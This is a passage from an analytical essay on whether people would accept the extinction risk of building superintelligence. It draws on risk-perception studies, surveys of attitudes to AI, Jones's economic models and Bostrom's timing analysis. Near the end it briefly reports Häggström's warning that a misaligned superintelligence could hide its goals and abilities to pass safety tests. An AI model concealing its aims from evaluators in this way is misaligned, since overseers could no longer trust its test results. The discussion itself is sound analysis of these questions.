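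People usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that actual risk and benefit should instead be positively related, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. An earlier study by Alhakami and Slovic found that people who like an activity judge it both safer and more useful than people who dislike it. Finucane and colleagues suggest that people derive both judgments from their feelings about a technology, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

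They tested this on 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. Half of the students had about five seconds for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on their feelings. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was only borderline statistically significant, but the correlation was negative for 49 of the 54 students. The League of Women Voters survey and its repeat found no such link across the 30 items, perhaps partly because different people judged the risks and the benefits, so no one's liking for an item could affect both ratings.

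A second experiment by the same team changed people's beliefs directly. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that the risks were high judged the benefits to be lower, even though the texts didn't discuss benefits. Those who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower. Only texts about low benefits left the perceived risk unchanged. Efendic and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove feelings are responsible, since people might reach the same answers by reasoning.

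Whatever the mechanism, this is a problem for the second premise. Someone who loves a new technology will often think it is safe, so they may take it up without any unusual taste for risk. This also fits Knight Lee's view that people who want faster AI development mostly think the danger is small. A developer who is excited about curing cancer may lower their estimate of extinction risk without having learned anything about it.

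### Farmers and new seed

Farming offers a better test of the premise, because economists can measure a farmer's risk attitude with lotteries and compare it with when that farmer switched to a new seed. Elaine Liu did this in *Time to Change What to Sow* (2013) with Chinese farmers who had decided when to adopt Bt cotton, which has a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insect pests. Farmers who were more risk averse or more loss averse adopted it later, which directly supports the second premise. But Liu ran the lotteries about a decade after the farmers first faced the choice, so their experience with the seed could have affected their attitudes.

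Liu also found that farmers who gave too much weight to small probabilities adopted Bt cotton earlier, possibly because they worried more about a rare but ruinous pest outbreak and used the seed as a kind of insurance against it.

In *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption* (2014), Bradford Barham and colleagues studied grain farmers in the American Midwest. The farmers' attitudes to gambles with known odds made little difference to when they adopted genetically modified crops. Farmers who disliked unknown odds adopted modified corn sooner than others did, but they were no quicker to adopt modified soy. The corn could resist insects, whose damage is hard to predict, while the soy could only tolerate weedkiller.

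Caution can lead people to adopt a new technology or to reject it. Suppose an old seed earns $100 an acre in three years out of four and $20 when pests strike, or $80 on average. A new seed resists the pests and earns $78 every year. A farmer who considers only the average keeps the old seed. A cautious farmer, who values income by its square root, switches, because the old seed is worth the same to this farmer as a certain $74 or so. But if the cautious farmer suspects a one in ten chance that the new seed will fail and earn nothing, the new seed is worth only about $63, and the farmer keeps the old one.

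Risk aversion therefore holds people back from a technology only if they think it adds more risk than it removes. For superintelligence, caution favours restraint only if people see the present as reasonably safe. Someone terrified of dying from cancer or old age might support building it as the cautious choice, as Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests.

### Attitudes to AI at work

The most detailed study of risk attitudes and opinions about AI is *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*, by the political scientists Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026). They analysed a November 2023 survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. For the main question, people rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, a gap of about half a point, and both averages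 were below the midpoint. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* compares the gap to the one between men's and women's views on trade.

The team measured risk attitude with a choice between a sure $1,000 and a coin flip for $2,000. Women chose the sure payment, the risk-averse option, more often than men did. Among people who chose the coin flip, men and women thought AI was about equally risky. They differed only among people who chose the sure payment.

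The other explanation the team tested was exposure, or how likely AI is to disrupt a person's work. They estimated it mainly from education, since people with degrees are probably better placed to adapt. People without degrees thought AI was riskier, but women still saw more risk than men at each level of education.

Single lottery questions are noisy, so it is notable that this one was related to opinions about AI at all. But people who like a coin flip may also differ from others in other ways, and the survey can't rule out that one of these explains their views on AI. The answers about AI also combine the size of the risks and benefits, and don't measure how much risk a person would accept.

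The survey also included an experiment in which participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% to 30%. When a net gain was certain, women supported the company's plan almost as strongly as men. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's averaged 2.98. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, women also became more supportive of government regulation when job losses were more likely, while men's views barely changed.

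Borwein and colleagues take this as evidence that risk causes some of the gap. Women's support nearly matches men's when the benefit is certain, which is good evidence that women don't object to AI as such. The result is weaker evidence about risk attitudes, because a 30% chance of a net gain in jobs is both less certain than a 100% chance and a much worse prospect. Women may have reacted more strongly because they expected to be among those who lost their jobs. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to vary the uncertainty while keeping the average effect on jobs the same.

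None of this evidence measures AI use. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (2025) did find that women report using AI less than men and feeling more anxious about it, but these differences could have many causes besides risk attitude.

In *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) connected risk tolerance with use more directly. In July 2025 they surveyed software developers at Microsoft and analysed 860 responses. The developers rated their usual tasks, such as writing code or fixing bugs, and said how often they used AI for each and how much they wanted its help. They also answered a questionnaire that measured their risk tolerance. When the researchers split the developers at the median for risk tolerance, the more tolerant half was more open to AI and used it more.

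This supports the second premise, but previous experience with AI was the strongest predictor of use that the researchers reported for the full sample. Developers who enjoyed trying new technology also used AI more, and a taste for novelty may be hard to distinguish from a tolerance for risk. The developers reported both their own risk tolerance and their own use, which may make the link look stronger than it is. The researchers excluded people with no experience of AI tools, so the study covers how much developers use AI but not who refuses to use it.

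Developers used AI more for tasks where they would take the blame for mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers used AI as a safeguard. The farmers who chose insect-resistant corn because they disliked uncertainty behaved similarly. But the link between blame and AI use was stronger among risk-tolerant developers, so the most cautious developers seem to have trusted this safeguard less.

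### Using a product and approving a gamble

Most people in these studies were deciding whether to take limited risks that fell largely on themselves. A farmer who plants a bad seed loses part of a harvest, and a developer who trusts a bad suggestion may have to explain a bug. The premise supports a forecast about superintelligence only if people who take such risks would also approve a technology that endangers everyone, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would.

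People seem to pay more attention to their own losses than to society's when they decide about a product. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* (2026) describes three survey experiments on generative AI with Chinese internet users. The prospect of losing their own property reduced their acceptance of the technology more than the prospect of a loss in social welfare did. If people mainly consider what a product could do to them, their use of it is weak evidence of how much danger to society they would approve.

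Refusing a product also does almost nothing to reduce a danger that everyone shares. Suppose a person thinks that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would never accept that risk. If they give up their chatbot, they lose something useful, and the chance of extinction stays at practically 10%, because one customer makes no noticeable difference to an AI company. They can consistently keep using it and vote for a ban. By contrast, a farmer who refuses a new seed avoids the risk that its crop will fail. Many people may therefore use AI products even if they would accept very little risk from AI, and they would have to choose between the products and lower risk only in a vote or some other collective decision.

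The experiment by Borwein and colleagues comes closer to such a decision because participants judged a plan that would affect other people, though only their jobs were at stake. Support fell among both men and women as the odds got worse, which suggests that approval of AI depends at least partly on the risk.

Supporters of the argument could drop the claim about risk attitudes and keep the claim about uptake. People who buy AI products because they are useful help pay for more powerful systems, whatever they think of the danger. Their spending would make restraint harder by giving companies money and governments a reason to protect a popular industry. The public would also be contributing to the gamble without having chosen it, so the forecast would depend much more on what developers and governments decide.

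## Risking extinction for greater wealth

The third premise is that the gamble on advanced AI can look reasonable by people's own standards. In the 90/10 vote, this depended on an invented number, U, the value of utopia. Economists can estimate part of U from data on how people trade money against their own safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used such data to study when a planner who cares about everyone should run an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. Most later economic work on this trade-off starts from this paper.

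### What extra consumption is worth

Jones measures wealth by consumption, which is what a person spends on goods and services in a year. The value of consumption follows a standard formula called utility with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of 0. The coefficient γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

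If γ is above 1, the utility gained from extra wealth shrinks so fast that total utility is bounded and never exceeds ū, however rich people become. A planner with a high γ may therefore turn down the gamble without any special fear of extinction, simply because more wealth would add little to lives that are already good.

### Six years of consumption for a year of life

Jones sets ū using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they pay $10 million in total and avoid one death on average. US government agencies use a figure of about this size when they assess safety rules.

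A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth a little over six years of consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. In the model, this value is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the utility of a small extra amount of consumption. Setting v to 6 at today's consumption gives

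v = 6 + log c when γ = 1

v = 7c − 1 when γ = 2

Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to enjoy and each extra dollar matters less to them. If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years of consumption to only 6.7 under log utility, but to 13 when risk aversion (γ) is 2.

The weak point is that Jones's formula takes people's willingness to pay $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk and extrapolates from it to a one in three chance of death. The figure also covers only what people would pay for their own safety, not what they would give for the survival of their children or of humanity.

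### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. The planner decides in advance how many years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk then arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, it keeps its new level of consumption forever.

Suppose the planner considers one more year. It would raise consumption by g in every future year, but with probability δ everyone would lose all of those years, each worth v years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v, so the planner stops when

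v(c) = g / δ

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, and a 1% annual risk, so the ratio of growth to risk is 10. At the start, running the AI for a year brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%, so the planner switches it on. With log utility, v reaches 10 when log c is 4, after consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at 1% annual risk is about 67%. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen only 57%, and the planner stops then.

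| Coefficient γ | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The row for 1.5 applies Jones's formula to a value that other economists consider realistic. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, whatever the coefficient. The same is true at any annual risk above about 1.7%.

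Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7%. The value of life is uncertain too. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, keeps the $10 million value of a life but puts average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With that figure, a planner with log utility who faces a 2% annual risk would run the AI for about five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction, instead of refusing to run it.

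The benefits may also come more slowly than the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks AI can't yet do will hold back growth, while a single weak link, such as a financial system vulnerable to hackers, could let AI do great harm early on. Growth of 5% at a 1% annual risk gives the same ratio of growth to risk as growth of 10% at 2%, and under the original figures the planner would not start.

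### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Jones's second model is closer to the 90/10 vote. The planner either uses AI forever or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which the planner would adopt AI.

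| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, utility today is 6 and its maximum is 7. Infinite wealth is therefore worth only 1.17 times as much as the present, which would justify an extinction risk of about 14%. But ordinary growth would move people toward the maximum anyway, providing half of this gain when later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk is 7.1%. Growth of 10% would provide most of the other half.

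Under log utility, utility has no upper bound, so a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and therefore prefers risk-aversion coefficients above 1. This preference is reasonable, but it means the cautious results come partly from choosing a formula that avoids reckless results.

The ceiling is also open to dispute. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post that explains and extends the model, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling over time. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicines or electronics. If so, an AI that invented things people can't now imagine would be worth more than the table shows, even if γ is 2.

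Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result with a similar formula. They consider 1.5 an empirically reasonable coefficient. With AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45% under log utility but only 0.28% when the coefficient is 1.5. (Their table gives this figure, which their text misprints as 0.0028%.)

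Growiec and Prettner reach a different result from Jones mostly because they place a higher value on life. They treat life at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the greatest possible utility, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. If we use Jones's value of 6 years of consumption and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The case for near-total caution therefore depends on a value of life about 70 times as high as the one in American safety rules.

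### Longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality affects the acceptable extinction risk much more than infinite wealth does. With 10% growth and a coefficient of 2, halving mortality raises that risk from 4.9% to 29.0%. Jones gives simpler figures, from 4% to 25% or more, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

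The ceiling doesn't limit the value of a second century of life, since each extra year is worth about as much as the earlier ones. In the model, the weight on future years falls by 2% a year, half from discounting and half from the chance of having died. Halving mortality lowers this rate to 1.5%, so the rest of a life is worth a third more and U is about 1.33. The acceptable risk is then 25%, before counting any gain in consumption. Without discounting, a life twice as long would be worth twice as much and would justify a 50% risk.

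Grace reported a 5 to 10% risk from surveys of researchers. A planner with a coefficient of 2 who believed that estimate would reject 10% growth alone, but would accept it if AI also halved mortality. The third premise is therefore much stronger for people who expect AI to extend their lives, as Bostrom's comparison with surgery assumes, than for people who expect it only to make them rich.

### Rich and poor

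Since life becomes more valuable as people get richer, Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble. With 10% annual growth, a 1% annual risk of extinction and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, everyone wants to stop the AI once their consumption reaches about $63,000. Someone who lives on $20,000 would run it for 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. The average American, who lives on $40,000, would stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk, while someone who lives on $80,000 would never start it.

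These people all have the same coefficient, so the poor person is no more risk-tolerant than the rich one but has more to gain. The Global Preference Survey's finding about African and Middle Eastern countries, by contrast, concerned risk tolerance itself.

The prediction also assumes that AI multiplies everyone's consumption by the same factor. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same risk of extinction for a much smaller reward and could reasonably be the most opposed. In any case, the countries that could build superintelligence first are mostly rich, so by this reasoning the people with the most influence over whether to build it would gain the least utility from extra wealth.

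### People who do not exist yet

The 25% figure makes sense even for someone who cares only about their own life. Jones's planner also counts future people, and giving them more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. The acceptable risk approaches zero as discounting disappears, because extinction would destroy an endless future.

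If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate stays the same in this model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and the planner adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried several ways of valuing a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a 52% risk, while one who gives each additional person less weight than the last accepts 8%. As harsimony also warns, a society that repeatedly accepts large risks will eventually be ruined. After five gambles with a 30% risk each, its chance of survival would be 17%.

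Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges that this could justify more caution. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), another paper by Growiec and Prettner, explains that births can make up for individual deaths in a family line, but not for extinction. A person who cares about their descendants might therefore accept a dangerous operation but refuse an equal risk of human extinction.

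### Waiting for a safer AI

In Jones's models, waiting doesn't make AI safer, and in the first model the economy grows only while the AI is running. Houlden relaxed both assumptions. With nearly log utility, and ordinary growth of 2% whenever the AI is off, a planner facing a 1% annual extinction risk runs AI for 15 years instead of 37. That lowers the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%, so the planner in the original model accepted some of the risk only because the model assumed no growth without AI.

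Houlden then considered a six-month pause for safety work that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger cut. Otherwise, the delay reduced welfare by more than the added safety increased it. These results call for caution because in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in a related calculation of the best length of pause, and pausing is preferable in more cases under the corrected code.

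Jones's second model seems more favourable to waiting. With 10% growth, a coefficient of 2 and no medical benefits, a year's delay reduces total welfare by about 0.2%, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would halve mortality, the threshold is about 0.6 points. Both thresholds are below the one point implied by Riggs's estimate of deaths during a delay.

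Forgoing AI may not be safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that many models assume no risk of extinction when technology stands still. If dangerous technologies already exist, progress can speed up solutions to them, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Growth can then reduce the total risk. This argument supports technological progress in general, but it supports a particular AI system only if that system removes more danger than it adds.

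### Paying to reduce the risk

A high value of life also justifies spending a lot on safety. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that society will build advanced AI and face a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

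The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation ignores future generations. Because the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

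A person can therefore accept the gamble and still want to spend heavily on improving the odds. Most planners in Jones's second model would adopt AI at a 1% risk, but large investments in safety can still be worthwhile at that level of risk. This weakens the argument that restraint is unlikely because people are willing to gamble, since even enthusiastic voters could support expensive safety rules or a delay that made AI safer.

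### What a single planner leaves out

No real decision-maker weighs everyone's gains and losses as the planner does. An AI company keeps much of the profit from moving faster, while nearly all of the loss from extinction would fall on people outside it. Jones calls these effects on others huge and thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. In the SIEPR article, Jones adds that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Also, even if a calculation favours AI for the average person, it doesn't establish that they have agreed to the risk.

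Other objections concern the models' assumptions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that this research assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm humans. If it might leave people alone, the extinction risk is lower than the chance of misalignment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. People who expect to lose their work or their influence over society could value a rich future much less than Jones estimates, and would then accept less risk to reach it.

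## Risking death for a longer life

Jones's planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved mortality, and a larger gain in lifespan could justify a larger risk. Many supporters of superintelligence hope for a cure for ageing, which could let people live for centuries. Nobody has faced that choice yet, but doctors often offer dying patients harsh treatments that probably won't work, and researchers have asked how small a chance of success patients would accept.

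### What cancer patients accept

In 1990, Slevin and colleagues asked 100 patients with newly diagnosed cancer at a London hospital what minimum chance of a cure would make a hypothetical course of chemotherapy with severe side effects worthwhile. The median answer was 1%, compared with 50% in a matched group of 100 people without cancer.

*Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* compares these results with a newer survey of melanoma patients, doctors and healthy people. In that survey, the treatment offered a 1% chance of living longer rather than a 1% chance of a cure. The table shows how many people in each study would take the treatment.

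| Group | 1% chance of a cure (Slevin) | 1% chance of longer survival (melanoma survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53% | 24% |
| Healthy people | 19% | 10% |
| Doctors | 20% of oncologists, 12.5% of general practitioners | 7% |
| Nurses | 13.5% | Not asked |

Patients were more than twice as willing as healthy people in both studies. At least in London, they also knew what they were agreeing to, since 50 of them gave much the same answers when asked again three months after starting treatment.

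Some patients are less willing. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998) describes interviews with 81 people who had already had chemotherapy. They imagined a patient with four months to live. A few would accept chemotherapy for one extra week, while others would refuse it even for two extra years. Only 22% chose it for three extra months, but 68% chose it if it would relieve symptoms without lengthening life.

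Patients can even be more cautious than their doctors. In *The outweigh of toxicity versus risk of recurrence for adjuvant interferon therapy*, German melanoma patients considered a drug that lowers the chance of the cancer coming back. To accept severe side effects, they wanted on average a 70% chance of being free of melanoma after five years, while doctors wanted 54%. Studies in the systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* found differences in both directions. In one, 42% of patients but only 18% of doctors thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life. In another, 60% of doctors but only 30% of patients would agree to a treatment with many side effects and very little prospect of a longer life.

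In most of these questions, people stake their comfort rather than their lives. Work by Lakdawalla and colleagues, discussed in *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, came closer to the gamble on AI. They offered cancer patients a choice between a fixed number of extra months and a treatment that might bring a much longer life or no extra time at all. According to the melanoma study, 77% preferred the gamble. Prospect theory would predict this if patients take a normal lifespan as their reference point, because a few extra months then still feel like a loss.

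Some health economists want to count this "value of hope" when they value a drug. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* raises the objection that hope can also do harm. A patient who spends years at medical school because she hopes for a cure may bitterly regret it when she learns she will soon die.

These studies give the third premise only limited support. They suggest that many people will gamble on a very small chance of success when the alternative is an early death. But most voters are healthy, and the healthy people in Slevin's study wanted a 50% chance of a cure before they would accept chemotherapy.

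### The standard gamble

The standard gamble, a question used by health economists, resembles the 90/10 vote even more closely. A person imagines living with an illness for the rest of their life. An interviewer then offers a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills the person at once. The interviewer changes p until the person finds the two options equally good.

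If death is worth 0 and full health is worth 1, a treatment with probability p of restoring full health and otherwise causing death has an expected utility of p. Someone indifferent between the treatment and life with the illness therefore values that life at p. For example, someone who would accept up to a 20% risk of death values life with the illness at 0.8. The 90/10 vote rests on the same calculation, with the present in place of the illness and utopia in place of full health.

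The method assumes that people maximise expected utility. If they instead judge outcomes against their present state and weigh losses more heavily than gains, they will turn down treatments that their own values would favour, which will make the illness look milder than it is. People can also easily give careless answers about a treatment that doesn't exist. Even so, the method would be a reasonable way to ask the public about a longer life, and it would produce better evidence than the hunches of Decker and Häggström.

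### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk a longer life could justify. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, a common comparison. The patient has severe heart disease and, without surgery, faces a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient would live many more years in better health.

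The paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist already and leaves out those who might exist later. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

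(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and x would have to be below one third.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the annual risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately is better than never launching when

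x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

This is again 1 − 1/U, with U equal to 35 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. Both examples count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people value distant years less, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3%, a year of life loses about 3% of its value for each year a person has to wait for it. Adding 0.03 to both m₀ and m₁ gives the break-even risks for someone with this rate.

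| Years left after a successful launch | Discount rate | Same quality of life | Twice the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 33% | 67% |
| 60 | 3% | 15% | 58% |
| 1,400 | None | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 | 3% | 44% | 72% |

A modest discount rate more than halves the 97% break-even risk, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. The result is still far above the 5 to 10% that Grace reported from surveys of researchers. By this calculation, the third premise holds for anyone who believes in the medical benefits and thinks the only alternative is never to have superintelligence.

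### How long to wait

Most people who want restraint would prefer a delay, during which researchers could make AI safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. People keep dying at the rate m₀ while they wait. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r = −ln(1 − g) and g is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

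Suppose, for example, that launching today would carry a 50% risk of death and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting the first year lowers the launch risk by five percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those who die would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points of risk and is clearly worthwhile. After about nine years, the launch risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of waiting would then remove about two points of risk and add about two, so it is time to launch.

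The formula gives these delays for other starting risks:

| Annual fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it hardly improves, people die during the wait and the technology becomes barely safer. If it improves very quickly, a year or two removes most of the danger, and there is little reason to wait longer. At a moderate pace, each year still reduces the danger enough to be worth the wait, and removing most of it takes many years.

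The 1,400 years matter less here than in the simple choice. If people could expect to live a million years, the best delay in the worked example would shrink by only about three months. When the gain is already enormous, the best delay depends mainly on the chance of living to see it, which a still longer life expectancy doesn't change. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, the best delay would be more than 19 years instead of nine.

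The death rate is more questionable. A constant risk of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it has far too many people dying soon. Bostrom also mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. At a death rate of 0.8% a year, the launch in the worked example should wait until the risk is down to about 6%, not 19%. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best launch point is at a risk somewhere between 6% and 19%. This correction matters most at the risks that many researchers consider realistic. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula leads to an immediate launch, while the lower death rate leads to a wait of four or five years.

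### Impatience, better lives and extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table applies them one after another to the same example, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
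| Extra years also lose value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes people more careful because it greatly reduces the value of distant centuries but barely reduces the importance of the risk of dying soon. However, if life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the delay, because an impatient person is more eager for the better life to begin. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person in this example would still wait about three and a half years, because waiting improves their chance of getting it.

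The last row allows for risk aversion over lifespan. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The paper represents this by raising the total value of a person's years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with this level of risk aversion would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining years.

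This is mild compared with the risk aversion in Jones's preferred models, where the value of extra wealth has a ceiling. With a power of 0.74, the value of a longer life has no upper limit. That may be right, since a century of good health starting at age 300 could be as enjoyable as one starting at 20. But nobody has measured how people value their thousandth year, and someone who thinks a few centuries would be plenty should accept less risk than these figures suggest.

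### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. After the easiest problems are solved, progress should slow again. In several of the paper's scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, then 5% and finally 2%.

How low the risk must be before a launch depends on how fast further work is reducing it. With a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good afterwards and no risk aversion, waiting at the 70% rate is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 3%. The threshold rises to 12% at the 25% rate, 37% at 5% and 53% at 2%. A pause is therefore very valuable in the first months but soon stops being worthwhile unless the system is extremely dangerous. Since a year of work on a finished system removes so much more risk than a year of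 work beforehand, it can even make sense to hurry towards AGI and pause when it arrives, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than a fixed delay. In one model, the finished system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and its probability of failing a safety test equals its risk. The average risk is 50% before any test, about 20% after a single pass and about 80% after a single failure. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones.

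This assumes that a dangerous system can't cheat. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals and abilities. Passing a safety test would then be much weaker evidence that a system is safe. The case for hurrying to AGI also depends on someone pausing at the end, when the technology is most valuable and rivals may be only months behind. Bostrom acknowledges that competition leaves a leading company little room to pause, but he still prefers that kind of pause to a government ban, which might last too long or push development into secret military projects.

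The best length of delay also depends on ordinary mortality. Waiting would become more dangerous if AI below the level of AGI helped people make new bioweapons or start wars, and less dangerous if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which age-related decline is about to fall by 90%. A 50-year delay might then be sensible, since people would lose no more from it than they now lose from a ten-year delay. Some critics think the analysis should centre on slower ageing and on brain preservation, which could let people who die during a delay benefit from superintelligence later. Bostrom agrees that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but replies that progress has been slow and that very few people sign up for preservation.

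### The old and the badly off

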